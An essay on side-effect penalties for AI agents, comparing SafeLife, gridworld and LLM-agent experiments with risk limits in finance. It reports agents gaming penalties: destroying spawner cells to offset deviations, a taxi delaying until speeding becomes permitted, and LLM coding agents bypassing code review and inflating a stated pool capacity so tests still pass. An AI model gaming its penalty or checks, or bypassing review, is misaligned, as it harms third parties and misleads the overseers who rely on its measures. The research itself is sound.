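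The older measure, which depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline state, didn't lead to interference even with the starting-state baseline. But this isn't to its credit. The agent couldn't restore the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and had no effect on the agent's choices. (Krakovna's article, written about an earlier version of the paper, reports that an agent with this kind of penalty did take the dish.)

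The inaction baseline penalizes the agent for keeping the vase safe, because the vase in the comparison world has already broken. Suppose the agent would need 6 steps to put the rescued vase back on the belt and wait for it to break. With γ at 0.99, the older measure gives a deviation of 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 0.06, at every step while the vase stays safe. The agent has already collected its reward of 50 and moving doesn't reduce that reward, so it does better by putting the vase back, however small λ is. Relative reachability creates the same incentive, because states with a broken vase are slightly further away from the agent than in the comparison world.

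With γ at 1, distance no longer matters. The agent could still break the vase, so neither measure registers a loss and the agent has nothing to offset. But if relative reachability counts gains as well as losses, the problem returns even with γ at 1, because rescuing the vase lets the agent reach states that it can't reach in the comparison world. The stepwise baseline solves the problem for every measure, because the rescued vase becomes part of the baseline, just as the delivered parcel did.

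The broken vase and the stolen dish are both displaced harm. The agent collects the same reward of 50 either way, and without the penalty it would rarely have done either. The penalty measures both objects, but the wrong baseline makes it count breaking the vase as a repair and the customer eating lunch as damage.

In the sushi world, the penalties with an inaction baseline raised the score from 0.8 without a penalty to nearly 1. Nobody had told the agent to leave the dish alone, so this result weakly supports the first view.

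For each penalty, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on a performance measure hidden from the agent. This makes the failures more convincing, because no weight they tried prevented them, but it makes the successes slightly less convincing, because designers in practice have no such score for choosing a weight. The test worlds also contain very little for a penalty to protect, so the experiments show how displaced harm can arise but not how common it is.

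### SafeLife without random change

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced the game in which AUP later reduced damage to green patterns, and tested a much simpler penalty in it.

The game follows Conway's rules. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell dies if it has fewer than two living neighbours or more than three. The agent earns 1 point for each red cell it removes and 3 for each living cell it adds to a marked square, and it loses those points if its work comes undone. Once it has done half the task, it can leave through an exit for 1 more point.

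The penalty is λ for every cell that differs from its starting state, whatever its colour, except the agent's own cell and the marked squares. If a cell returns to its starting state, the agent gets λ back.

Wainwright and Eckersley scored damage differently, using the measure later used for AUP. It is based on how far cells would have to move to match a grid the agent never touched. To allow for random change, they let both grids keep running after the episode, sampled 1,000 states from each, and compared how often each type of cell occupied each square. Here the result is scaled so that 0 means no damage and 1 means roughly the most damage the agent could do. They kept this measure out of training because agents trained on it would only have learned to pass the test.

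The table gives averages over 100 levels in which nothing changes unless the agent changes it. Each agent played every level ten times.

| λ | Removing red cells: task done | Green damage | Adding cells: task done | Green damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 1.5 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 2.0 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.13 |

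In the removal levels, raising λ from 0 to 1.0 cut damage by 30% and performance by 8%. Damage per unit of work fell by about a quarter, so the agent was more careful as well as less active. In the levels where the agent adds cells, the same increase in λ cut damage per unit of work by about 31%, to 0.5. Raising λ to 1.5 left that ratio unchanged. Total damage still fell by more than a third, but only because the agent did less.

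This is good evidence that the penalty works on what it measures. We can learn little from it about unmeasured harm, because the penalty counts green cells, and the starting state is a sound baseline for a grid that would otherwise not change.

Side effects also fell by 30–50% early in training without any penalty, as the agent learned to concentrate on its task. They then stopped falling, although its performance kept improving. Comparing a half-trained agent without a penalty to a fully trained one with a penalty would therefore be misleading, because part of the difference would come from the extra training.

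### SafeLife with random change

Other levels contain spawners, which keep producing living yellow cells at random. If the agent disturbs the yellow patterns, they soon grow back, whereas disturbed green patterns usually don't. Because the yellow patterns are random, the test measure gives them a damage score of about 0.1 even if the agent never touches them.

| Task | λ | Task done | Steps per episode | Green damage | Yellow damage |
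|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing red cells | 0 | 0.76 | 131 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| | 0.5 | 0.70 | 988 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| | 1.0 | 0.29 | 998 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| | 1.5 | 0.01 | 1,001 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Adding cells | 0 | 0.48 | 867 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| | 0.5 | 0.39 | 999 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| | 1.0 | 0.29 | 996 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| | 1.5 | 0.03 | 1,001 | 0.07 | 0.27 |

In the removal levels, a penalty weight of 0.5 reduced green damage slightly and raised yellow damage from nothing detectable to nearly the maximum. This happened because the penalty, as in the sushi world, also applies to changes the agent didn't cause. New yellow cells count as deviations because they weren't there at the start. If a spawner keeps 20 cells alive that were dead at the start, the agent loses 10 points at this weight, as much as it earns for removing ten red cells, and it gets the points back by killing the yellow cells. Wainwright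 and Eckersley report that in an otherwise empty region with spawners, such an agent would rather destroy the spawners than let them produce anything.

The penalty also made the agent stay longer. During training, the exit led straight to another level, where fresh yellow cells would soon bring another large penalty, so an agent that had already cleared its level was better off staying there. The average episode grew from 131 steps to 988, just under the limit of 1,000.

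This is displaced harm. The penalised agent did slightly less of its task than the unpenalised one, so extra work can't explain the damage. As with the vase, the penalty did measure this effect. It counted every yellow cell, but compared the cells with the wrong baseline.

With the penalty, green damage fell by 0.05 and yellow damage rose by 0.82, so the penalty was worth having only if people care at least 16 times as much about green damage. They may, since yellow patterns grow back, but that depends on what the patterns stand for. The game's official safety score counts only green cells, so anyone who relied on it would conclude that the penalty had made the agent safer. The later AUP results also count only green cells, although AUP's stepwise baseline shouldn't create the same incentive to damage yellow patterns.

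Raising the weight eventually removed the displaced harm, but only after the agent had stopped doing most of its task. At a weight of 1.0, the agent did less than half as much of its task as the unpenalised agent, yet still wrecked the yellow patterns. At 1.5, it did almost nothing, and both kinds of damage nearly disappeared.

The results for adding cells are harder to explain. The penalty and the baseline are the same, but yellow damage didn't rise until the weight reached 1.5. This may be because an agent trained to remove red cells is already good at killing cells, while one trained to build patterns would have to learn how. Wainwright and Eckersley don't test this explanation. If it is right, an agent displaces harm only when it is capable enough to act on the incentive, and a weak agent in a test may look safer than a stronger one would.

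We also can't tell how the penalty affected green cells in these levels. At a weight of 0.5, green damage and performance fell by almost the same proportion, so the damage may have fallen only because the agent did less. At 1.0, green damage per unit of work was about 40% higher than without a penalty, but this is weak evidence because the agents did such different amounts of work.

In a last set of levels, the agent only had to reach the exit, past fragile green patterns and robust yellow ones.

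| λ | Levels completed | Steps per episode | Green damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.0% | 473 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 6.7% | 968 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 3.4% | 980 | 0.75 |

Even small penalty weights stopped the agent from finding the exit, and damage to green cells went up. The agent had no memory and often got stuck in loops, so it may have damaged more green cells just because it wandered for twice as long. That makes the increase weak evidence of displaced harm. No weight in the table gives an agent that can be fairly compared with the unpenalised one.

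The results vary widely between the levels averaged here, and they appear to come from one trained agent per weight. A drop of 0.05 in green damage might not recur in a second training run, though a rise of 0.82 in yellow damage is much harder to attribute to chance.

Replacing the starting state with a plain inaction baseline wouldn't be a simple fix. In a grid with random cells, two runs without the agent soon differ, so the grid would end up far from any single comparison state even if the agent touched nothing. The test measure avoids this by averaging over 1,000 states, but that is too slow to do throughout training and requires a complete simulation of the world.

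### A penalty for harming an absent team

Gridworld agents learn from a penalty over thousands or millions of steps. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) tested a penalty on agents built from large language models. These agents could read about the penalty in their instructions.

Two agents work in a shared code repository, each with its own tasks and files. One agent, the requester, can't finish its tasks without a change to a file that belongs to the other, the owner. The requester is supposed to send such changes to a reviewer, but the reviewer stops answering after two practice tasks. The owner can make the change itself, although nobody has told it to help. Choudhury and colleagues call such an edit a favour. It breaks no access rule but bypasses the review.

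Other teams also rely on the shared files but have no agent present to object. In the tasks used to test the penalty, the owner's obvious edit, such as raising a size limit for everybody, breaks an absent team's software. A more careful edit, such as adding a separate limit for the requester, gives the requester what it needs and breaks nothing.

Both agents earn 10 points for each hidden test that their own work passes. With the penalty, they also lose 10 points for each failed test belonging to the absent teams. The agents read about the penalty in their instructions and received a running record of the points they had lost, but they didn't train on the penalty.

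Two other versions had no penalty but gave the agents reports on the damage from earlier tasks. The basic report listed the failing tests and the files responsible, and the detailed report also identified the exact edit. Each version covered 200 tasks, and the counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Version | Favours | Harmful favours | Safe favours | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
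| No penalty | 155 | 68 | 87 | 43.9% |
| Penalty | 141 | 34 | 107 | 24.1% |
| Basic damage report | 165 | 42 | 123 | 25.5% |
| Detailed damage report | 174 | 36 | 138 | 20.7% |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours, to 34. It also reduced favours overall, from 77.5% of tasks to 70.5%, and the requester's success rate fell by the same amount. The drop in favours was 14 tasks out of 200, which could be chance. If the agents had only done fewer favours, with the same share going wrong, about 62 would have been harmful, so most of the improvement came from safer edits.

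The damage reports worked about as well as the penalty without taking away any points, and favours became more common instead of less. Since the penalty came with its own running record of harm, the agents may have been responding mainly to that information rather than to the lost points, but the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

The experiment is less informative about harm that the penalty leaves out. The same tests determined both the penalty and the count of harmful favours, so an edit that passed them would count as safe even if it caused trouble elsewhere. One pair of runs shows how this might happen. Without the penalty, the owner tripled one service's share of a processing pool, which left less capacity for each unit of the pool. With the penalty, it tripled the share and also raised the pool's stated capacity from 1,200 to 1,680, so that the numbers balanced. Choudhury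 and colleagues count the second edit as harmless but note that nothing in the test shows the extra capacity exists. If it didn't, the absent teams would be no better off than before, and the tests would no longer reveal the problem.

The study does record one effect that the penalty ignores, the bypassing of review. With and without the penalty, there was one unreviewed edit for every task the requester completed, because the requester had almost no other way to succeed. If bypassing review is a harm, it is residual harm. In a separate test where the reviewer always answered, the agents did no favours, and the requester completed 93% of its tasks instead of 54%.

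Choudhury and colleagues also recorded how favours came about. With the penalty, the requester asked the owner for help less often, and favours in response to a direct request fell from 82 to 48, while favours that the owner volunteered after seeing a request meant for the reviewer rose from 73 to 93. Someone who objects to uninvited edits might see this rise as displaced harm. However, volunteered favours also rose with the damage reports, to 85 and 98, so the lost points may not have caused the rise.

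A rule against asking had a clearer effect of this kind. In another 200 tasks, half of them without any trap, Choudhury and colleagues told the agents to send requests only to the reviewer. Direct requests stopped, and so did the 69 favours that had followed them. Volunteered favours rose from 103 to 122, so the total fell, but the owner made up for part of the loss. The share of harmful favours among the trap tasks stayed at about 44%.

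The same study shows harm falling because work falls. When the owner had 8 turns per task instead of 15, the share of tasks with favours dropped from 86% to 43%, while the share of favours that were harmful hardly changed. Damage fell by about half, although the agents were no more careful.

All these tests used a single model, GPT-6-Luna. Without any penalty, the share of harmful favours in the same set of tasks ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 75% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. A penalty would have little to improve in Claude Sonnet 5.5 and might work quite differently in Gemini 3.7 Flash.

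### Agents that bring about their own exceptions

Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, found norm avoidance in a reinforcement-learning agent. Norm avoidance means obeying a rule while defeating its purpose, as some people did during the Covid lockdowns when they adopted dogs partly because dog owners were allowed out for walks.

The agent drives a taxi around a grid, picks up a passenger and takes them to a building. It must not speed unless the taxi is late, and the program treats the taxi as late whenever it carries a passenger in the evening. The agent always limits itself to the actions with the fewest expected violations and uses reward only to choose among them. This is like a penalty with unlimited weight.

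In one version of the world, every step lowers the agent's reward, so it does the job without delay. In another, steps don't lower the reward until the passenger is on board. The agent trained in that version waited for the evening, when it could drive fast without breaking the rule, and earned the highest possible reward with no violations.

A count of violations would make this agent look perfect. Classifying the harm requires knowing what the taxi does without the rule, but Alcaraz tested only agents that had it. Judging from the rewards, a taxi with no rule could presumably speed immediately. In that case the speeding is residual, since it happens with or without the rule, and the passenger's long wait is displaced, since only the rule gives the taxi a reason to delay.

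Alcaraz proposes to extend what the agent measures. The agent learns to predict when a rule will stop applying, and it counts as responsible if it chose an action that made this more likely than some other action would have. It then avoids taking advantage of exceptions it caused. Alcaraz compares three versions of this idea in six small test cases, including a tram that waits at a stop until it is late enough to be allowed to speed. An agent that only maximised its reward behaved properly in one of the six cases, while the three versions did so in four, five and all six, respectively.

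Each case has only a few states and no randomness, and the cases and the remedies have the same designer, so a perfect score is weak evidence. The best two versions also need a list of the agent's legitimate goals, because a good reason for being late should count as an excuse. Even with that list, they protect only the purposes behind rules that somebody has written down.

Alcaraz doesn't expect norm avoidance in ordinary constrained reinforcement learning, where the designer limits some cost, because such limits typically have no exceptions to exploit, but they can still leave a cost out. To test whether a limit displaces harm, researchers could limit one cost, record a second that never enters training, and compare agents with and without the limit at the same level of task success. They could do this in SafeLife, whose test measure already records damage to green and yellow cells separately.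 They would limit changes to green cells during training and then measure the damage to yellow ones.

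## Did limits on measured risk move risk elsewhere? The record in finance

For decades, financial regulators have in effect been running the test proposed for SafeLife. They limit one measured risk, and researchers can then check whether the risks the limit doesn't cover have changed.

### A limit on the chance of a large loss

Value at risk at 1% is the loss exceeded in at most 1% of cases. It doesn't depend on how large the losses in those cases are. In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, Basak and Shapiro (2001) worked out how a rational investor would respond to a cap on value at risk.

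In a made-up example, an investor has 100 to invest and gains 5 in an ordinary year. The portfolio loses 15 in a slump, which has a probability of 4%, and 40 in a crash, which has a probability of 0.8%. A regulator then caps value at risk at 10. The investor has a 4.8% chance of losing 15 or more, so the portfolio's value at risk is 15, which exceeds the limit.

Suppose a contract that pays 1 in a slump costs 0.06, which is 1.5 times its average payout, and a contract that pays 1 in a crash costs 0.024, which is 3 times its average payout. Crash protection has the higher markup because money is scarcest in a crash. The investor spends 0.30 on slump protection to cover a loss of 5, and raises the 0.30 by selling crash protection, which requires the investor to pay 12.5 in a crash.

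| | Ordinary year | Slump | Crash | Value at risk (1%) | Expected shortfall (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the limit | Gains 5 | Loses 15 | Loses 40 | 15 | 35 |
| After the limit | Gains 5 | Loses 10 | Loses 52.5 | 10 | 44 |

The portfolio now meets the limit and earns just as much in an ordinary year, but it loses 12.5 more in a crash than it did before, and that extra loss is displaced harm.

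The investor in Basak and Shapiro's model maximises the expected utility of final wealth, while keeping the probability of ending below some floor to at most α. If the market does well, the investor takes the gains. If it does moderately badly, the investor has bought just enough protection to finish at the floor. The investor buys no protection against the very worst outcomes, whose total probability is α, because protection is most expensive there. The set of unprotected outcomes doesn't depend on the investor's wealth or taste for risk. Because the floor costs money, the investor ends up with less than an investor with no limit in both the good outcomes and the worst ones.

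Basak and Shapiro calculated the size of this effect for a range of time horizons, limits and attitudes to risk. In the worst outcomes, an investor with a value-at-risk limit lost 1% to 10% more than an investor with no limit, and often 2 to 10 times as much as one with a limit on expected losses. Only the first comparison shows how much harm the limit displaced, because the second is between two kinds of limit. By that measure, most of the loss in a crash was residual, since an investor with no limit would have lost nearly as much.

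The limit also affects when the investor takes risks. When the market has fallen a long way and the date for checking the limit is near, a rebound would bring the investor back to the floor, while a further fall would lead to outcomes that the limit doesn't cover. The investor therefore holds more shares than an investor without the limit would. In a model market with such investors, prices swing more widely when the market is down and less widely when it is up, so the limit can affect people who aren't subject to it. Basak and Shapiro suggest that this might help explain the large losses of some banks and hedge funds in August 1998, but they don't test this explanation.

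Other models give milder results. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) allow prices to jump and find that the investor then moves towards insuring every outcome, which reduces the problem. *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices*, by Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg, builds partly on Basak and Shapiro's model and finds that investors with value-at-risk limits tend to make markets calmer, but with undesirable effects in some cases.

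### Riskier bonds in the same class

American insurers must hold capital (money from their owners that can absorb losses) against the bonds they buy. In the years before and during the 2008 financial crisis, regulators sorted bonds into six classes by credit rating. An insurer needed $0.30 of capital for every $100 of bonds rated from AAA down to A, $0.96 for bonds rated BBB, and $16.96 for bonds rated CCC. The requirement was the same for every bond in a class, even though some were riskier than others. Riskier bonds usually promise a higher yield, so an insurer could earn more without holding more capital by choosing the riskiest bonds in a class.

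Becker and Ivashina (2015), in *Reaching for Yield in the Bond Market*, tested whether insurers did this, using quarterly records of the bonds held by insurers, mutual funds and pension funds from 2004 to 2010. The 2012 working paper describes a sample of 3,709 newly issued bonds from 320 firms. Mutual funds and pension funds didn't face these capital charges, so they served as the comparison. For each new bond, Becker and Ivashina calculated insurers' share of the three groups' combined holdings and checked whether it was larger for bonds with higher yields.

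Before the crisis, insurers held a larger share of the higher-yielding bonds among those rated AAA to A, which all carried the same capital charge. According to Becker and Ivashina's summary, insurers held 72% of the lowest-yielding quarter of these bonds and 88% of the highest-yielding quarter. The working paper has a wider gap, from 63% to 86%, but it includes BBB bonds, which required three times as much capital, so the AAA-to-A comparison is a cleaner test.

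The higher yields reflected extra risk, not skill at picking bonds. The bonds insurers favoured didn't end up earning higher returns, and their prices were more volatile. Becker and Ivashina used the market price of insurance against default as a second measure of risk. Among bonds in the safest class, the quarter with the cheapest default insurance had a 1% chance of falling into a lower class within three months, compared with 6% for the quarter with the most expensive.

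Several findings link this behaviour to the capital rule. Insurers with little capital to spare did it more. The pattern also disappeared in the second half of 2007 and came back in the second half of 2009, so a fixed preference for certain kinds of bonds can't explain it. But the rule, which required no extra capital for the added risk, wasn't the only influence. Managers also had their own reasons to take that risk. Insurers' accounts record a bond's promised yield as income unless it defaults, which makes high-yield bonds look good until they do. Among listed insurers, those with better corporate governance showed less of the pattern.

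As with the chemical plant whose penalty treated oxygen and poison alike, we need to know what would have happened without the charge. Insurers bought more than twice as many new investment-grade bonds (those rated BBB or better) as mutual funds and pension funds together, but less than half as many riskier ones. Without the charge, they might have bought more of the riskiest classes of bonds. All the insurers in the study were subject to the charge, so we can't tell from it whether the charge raised or lowered their total risk.

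Still, insurers that had taken more risk within the classes lost more of their stock-market value in 2008. Riskier firms with investment-grade ratings also issued more bonds when insurers were most eager to buy them, so the insurers' behaviour may have increased risky borrowing across the economy.

### Estimates that set their own capital charge

One response to broad classes is to measure each asset's risk separately, as banking regulators did. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, introduced a few broad classes in 1988. Critics soon objected that banks, like insurers, could earn more from the riskier assets in a class without needing more capital. A new agreement, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let banks set their capital using their own models of how likely each borrower was to default.

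Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied the results in Germany from 2008 to 2012 in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022). Their sample covers corporate loans of at least €1.5 million from 1,603 banks, 45 of which adopted the new models. The figures below come from the 2021 working paper.

Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank's estimates of default risk determined its capital charge for some loans but not for others. Sometimes two banks lent to the same firm in the same year and only one bank's estimate affected its capital. Both estimates were of the chance that the firm would default within a year, so they should have been about the same.

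This comes close to comparing a penalised agent with an unpenalised one. For the same firm in the same year, the estimate was 22% to 29% lower when it affected the bank's capital. The averages over all the loans differ by a similar amount.

| | Estimate affects capital | Estimate doesn't affect capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, by year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
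| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Default-rate estimates that affected capital were too low in every year of the study, which included a recession and a recovery. Estimates that didn't affect capital were close to the actual rate or slightly too high.

The errors were largest where they saved the most capital. Under the formula, a small reduction in estimated risk lowers the capital requirement much more for a safe borrower than for a risky one. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks reported an average default risk of 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted. This underestimate reduced the capital needed for every €100 of unsecured lending from €6.10 to €1.90. Behn and colleagues calculate that the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more, if the formula had used actual default rates for the unsecured part of these loans.

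Banks also charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they underestimated, which suggests they knew these loans were riskier than they reported. Behn and colleagues had to infer the interest rates from repayments and company accounts, which they could do for only a small part of the sample.

Banks underestimated defaults by more on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made the year before it. The shortfall was about 0.8 percentage points larger in 2009 and 1 point larger in 2010. Some of the information that goes into the banks' models is subjective, such as an opinion of a firm's managers, and loan officers may have left out bad news. Banks don't seem to have lowered their estimates for existing loans when a portfolio moved to the new system, a change supervisors would probably have noticed.

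Unlike the insurers, which bought different bonds, a bank could lend to the same firm and report a lower risk, much as one of the coding agents raised a pool's stated capacity to make the numbers balance. Banks that adopted the models under the reform also increased their lending by about 9% compared with the other banks, especially to firms with low estimated risk. Capital fell furthest short on these loans, so the growth in lending is better evidence of displaced risk than the low estimates alone.

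Behn and colleagues conclude that simpler rules with less room for discretion could work better. But the insurers had a simple rule and still found the riskiest bonds within each class. Designers of side-effect penalties face the same choice between simple and detailed rules. If a penalty counts every broken object equally, an agent can break the valuable ones without incurring a larger penalty. If it uses a detailed estimate of impact, the agent may find cases where the estimate is too low. This is a particular concern when the estimate depends on the agent's own experience, as in AUP.

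### Bias without anyone intending it

Measured risk can be lower than actual risk even if nobody tries to cheat, because of what economists call a winner's curse. Suppose three banks estimate a firm's chance of default at 0.5%, 1% and 1.5%, and the true figure is 1%. The estimates are right on average. But the bank with the lowest estimate needs the least capital, so it can offer the cheapest loan and win the business. The official record then contains only that bank's estimate of 0.5%.

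Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened in Germany, but the interest rates suggest it wasn't the whole explanation, because a bank that believed its own low risk estimate would have had no reason to charge the borrower more. For loans to the same firm in the same year, banks with less spare capital also reported lower risk, which is hard to explain by chance errors.

Investors face a similar problem when they choose portfolios by optimisation. In 1989, Richard Michaud described portfolio optimisers as "estimation-error maximizers", because they favour assets whose estimated returns are too high or whose estimated risks are too low. Shepard's correction for optimised portfolios addresses the same bias. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal later compared many optimised strategies with dividing the money equally among the assets. None was consistently better than equal division on data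 that hadn't been used to choose the portfolios. The results show that estimation errors can cancel out the benefits of optimisation, but don't show that anyone exploited a rule.

More data would reduce random estimation errors, but it would do little about errors that arise because safe and risky bonds in the same class carry the same capital charge, or because loan officers leave out bad news. A designer who finds that a penalty has underestimated an agent's impact therefore needs to know whether the measure was noisy or left something out.

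### What the limits achieved

The same studies contain some evidence for limits. Insurers mostly stayed away from the bond classes with the highest charges. German banks that adopted the models expanded their lending most to firms with low estimated risk, as regulators had intended, although the banks' risk estimates were least reliable for those firms. Even in Basak and Shapiro's model, the value-at-risk limit protects the investor against moderately bad outcomes.

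In their model, a better measure can remove the displacement. The limit is instead placed on expected losses below the floor, with losses given more weight in outcomes that are expensive to insure. An investor under this limit still leaves some of the loss in the worst outcomes uninsured, but loses less there than an investor with no limit, and never puts a larger fraction of the portfolio into stocks than that investor would.

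The Basel Committee has since made a related change, replacing value at risk at 1% with expected shortfall at 2.5% in its revised standard for banks' trading activities. In the example of the slump and the crash, selling crash protection to pay for slump protection reduces value at risk from 15 to 10 but raises expected shortfall at 2.5% slightly, from 23.0 to 23.6, so the trade would not help the investor meet a limit on expected shortfall. Adoption has been slow, and the European Union and the United Kingdom have postponed the new standard until at least 2027.

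Expected shortfall doesn't remove banks' incentive to keep their risk estimates low. For that problem, Behn and colleagues point to other parts of the Basel reforms, which give banks less freedom in their modelling and limit how far the models can reduce their required capital.

None of this evidence compares a regulated industry with the same industry left unregulated. The German study comes closest, but it compares two ways of setting capital requirements. It shows that the choice of measure matters, but not whether banks would have been safer with no requirement.

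### From banks to trained agents

Basak and Shapiro's result should carry over to agents more easily than the evidence from insurers and banks. The investor in their model only maximises an objective while meeting a limit, as a trained agent does if its designer limits the probability of harm. Unlike insurers and banks, the investor has no accounts to improve or supervisor to mislead.

Suppose a delivery robot carries crockery on 4% of its trips and a glass cabinet on 0.8%, and always drops them unless it takes time to strap them down. Its designer allows breakages on at most 1% of trips. The robot can meet this limit by strapping down the crockery and leaving every cabinet loose. If it carries the cabinets as it did before, the broken glass is residual harm. But if it makes up the lost time by driving faster with the cabinets, and so breaks other things when they fall, the extra damage is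 displaced harm.

Bankers and insurers can read a rule and plan a way round it. A trained agent can get round a rule without understanding it or wanting to avoid it, because training reinforces whatever earns a higher score. The SafeLife agent that destroyed yellow cells, for example, had no written rules to read. However, an agent that learns by trial and error has to come across a loophole before training can reinforce it. Agents built from language models are more like bankers in this respect, since they can read about a penalty.

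In one respect, finance probably makes displacement look more common than it would be for agents. Investors demand a higher return for more risk, so an insurer that finds a risk the rule ignores will usually find a higher yield too. Most unmeasured side effects bring the agent no such reward. The parcel robot, for example, gains nothing by dirtying a rug. We should expect more displacement where causing the unmeasured harm saves the agent time or resources.

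In another respect, the problem may be worse in reinforcement learning than in finance. Banks lose money when borrowers default, so they have a reason to care about risks that the rule misses. Their higher interest rates suggest that they did take those risks into account. The parcel robot has no reason to avoid damaging the rug if its penalty doesn't measure that damage.

Regulators can also revise a rule after it fails, though this often takes years and may create new gaps. In 2010, American regulators changed insurers' capital charges for collateralised loan obligations, which are securities backed by pools of corporate loans. *Insurance companies and the growth of corporate loans securitization* (2022) explains that the change let insurers place some of these securities in a class with a lower charge than their credit ratings implied. Regulators didn't repeal the change until 2019. Over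 the decade to 2019, insurers' holdings of these securities grew almost ninefold, to $125 billion, and tilted towards the riskier ones. The paper points to the coarse capital rules as a reason. In 2021, regulators replaced the insurers' six bond classes with a more detailed schedule.

A penalty fixed before training gets no such corrections. But an agent that has stopped learning can't look for new ways around its penalty, while banks and insurers can respond to every new rule. If the agent's designers find displaced harm in testing, they can change the penalty and retrain the agent before anyone relies on it.

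German supervisors had trouble finding the harm because they couldn't see the interest rates on the loans, and they assessed each model separately, which made it hard to tell a biased model from bad luck. Behn and colleagues found it by combining many banks' loans and comparing the models' estimates with actual defaults. To find harm that a penalty misses, a designer would similarly need a record of harm that doesn't come from the penalty's own measure.

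## Can a penalty cover more and still let the agent work?

A designer who finds that a robot has been staining rugs can broaden what the penalty measures, but a broad measure also counts harmless changes. An agent that loses reward for every change may do best by standing still. Similarly, the SafeLife agents did almost nothing when the penalty had a large weight.

A short calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose the careful way of doing a job earns a reward of g and causes c units of measured change. A harmful shortcut earns h more and causes k more units of change. Standing still earns nothing and changes nothing. The agent does the job carefully only if

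h / k < λ < g / c.

For the parcel robot with the six-step route around the vase, g is 4, h is 2, and c and k are both 1, so λ again ranges from 2 to 4. If the measure omits vases, k is 0 and no weight is large enough to protect them. If the measure counts many harmless changes, c is large, and any weight that still lets the robot work may be too small to protect anything.

### When every action changes a great deal

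Lindner and colleagues point out that in a chaotic environment, where tiny differences grow into large ones, almost any action leaves the world very different from how inaction would have left it. Suppose the robot delays a few people in the corridor by some seconds, and this changes 1,000 measured things in the city a month later. Now c is 1,001 instead of 1, so the robot takes the careful route only if λ is below about 0.004. But it still prefers that route to the shortcut only if λ is above 2, so no value of λ makes it take the careful route.

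A more capable agent makes this worse because it can foresee more of these consequences, so the penalty includes more changes. Making the agent worse at prediction would shrink the penalty, but it would also make the agent worse at foreseeing harm. The problem matters less if only unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, have such wide effects, because a heavy penalty on those actions doesn't interfere with ordinary work.

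One answer is to describe the world coarsely. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest choosing millions or billions of varied features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night sky at the South Pole and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. People needn't care about any of these features, but Armstrong and Levinstein hope that an AI can't gain great power without disturbing some of them.

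They also compare probabilities instead of actual outcomes. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who votes for Alice partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins by one vote. The breakfast changed the result. But if Alice's chance was 50% whatever the voter ate, the change in probability is zero, and so is the penalty. One of their formulas is

R = max |P(V | AI on) − P(V | AI off)|,

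where V is a combination of values for all the features, and R is the largest difference for any combination.

Under this formula, R is large when an AI controls everything but tiny when it controls a single feature, even if that feature is whether a town floods. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no features, each equally likely to go either way when the AI is off, so that each of the 1,024 combinations has a probability of about 0.1%. If the AI takes complete control of one feature, half the combinations rise to about 0.2% and the rest drop to zero, so R is only about 0.001. If it controls all ten, R is about 0.999. Adding up the differences over all combinations would register the flood, but it would also let slight shifts in many harmless features add up to a large penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein say only that "softer" versions of their formula might work as well.

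Lindner and colleagues favour comparing probabilities, but in 2021 they knew of no working penalty that did so. SafeLife's test score makes a similar comparison but is too slow to use in training.

Coarse features also leave out small things, such as one vase in one office. Small causes can still have large effects that even a coarse description would include. The robot's movements, for example, might eventually alter the weather. Lindner and colleagues add that an advanced system may predict better with its own features, and the designer could not then control how fine they are.

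### When doing nothing is dangerous

A cleaning robot can usually stop without harming anyone, but a car on a motorway can't. As in the example of the spilt coffee, a stepwise inaction baseline therefore compares every safe manoeuvre with a crash. Measuring inaction from the start of the journey instead doesn't help if the car was already moving when the software took over from a human driver.

The made-up scores below show the effect on a penalty like AUP. They give the average value of several goals after each action.

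| Action | Average value | Any change from inaction | Loss compared with inaction | Loss compared with lane-keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the lane | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Scrape the barrier | 5 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Do nothing and crash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

A measure that counts any change from inaction penalizes the safest action most. A measure that counts only losses, like the one Tong and colleagues use with the stepwise baseline, penalizes none of the actions. With lane-keeping as the baseline, the penalties are in the right order.

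The designer therefore needs a policy that is known to be safe. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could write one, but they warn that this takes time and isn't always feasible. They consider finding a safe policy an open problem that researchers must solve before side-effect penalties can be used for tasks like driving. Staying in lane is unsafe if a lorry has stopped ahead, so a lane-keeping rule would need many exceptions, each specific to driving.

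Another possibility is to compare the agent with a person. Marklund and colleagues describe a 2021 proposal by Kosoy to judge an agent's performance against that of one that always hands the decision to a human. For the car, the baseline would be a prediction of what the human driver would have done. This avoids comparing safe driving with a crash, but the baseline's quality depends on how safely the person drives and how accurately their actions are predicted.

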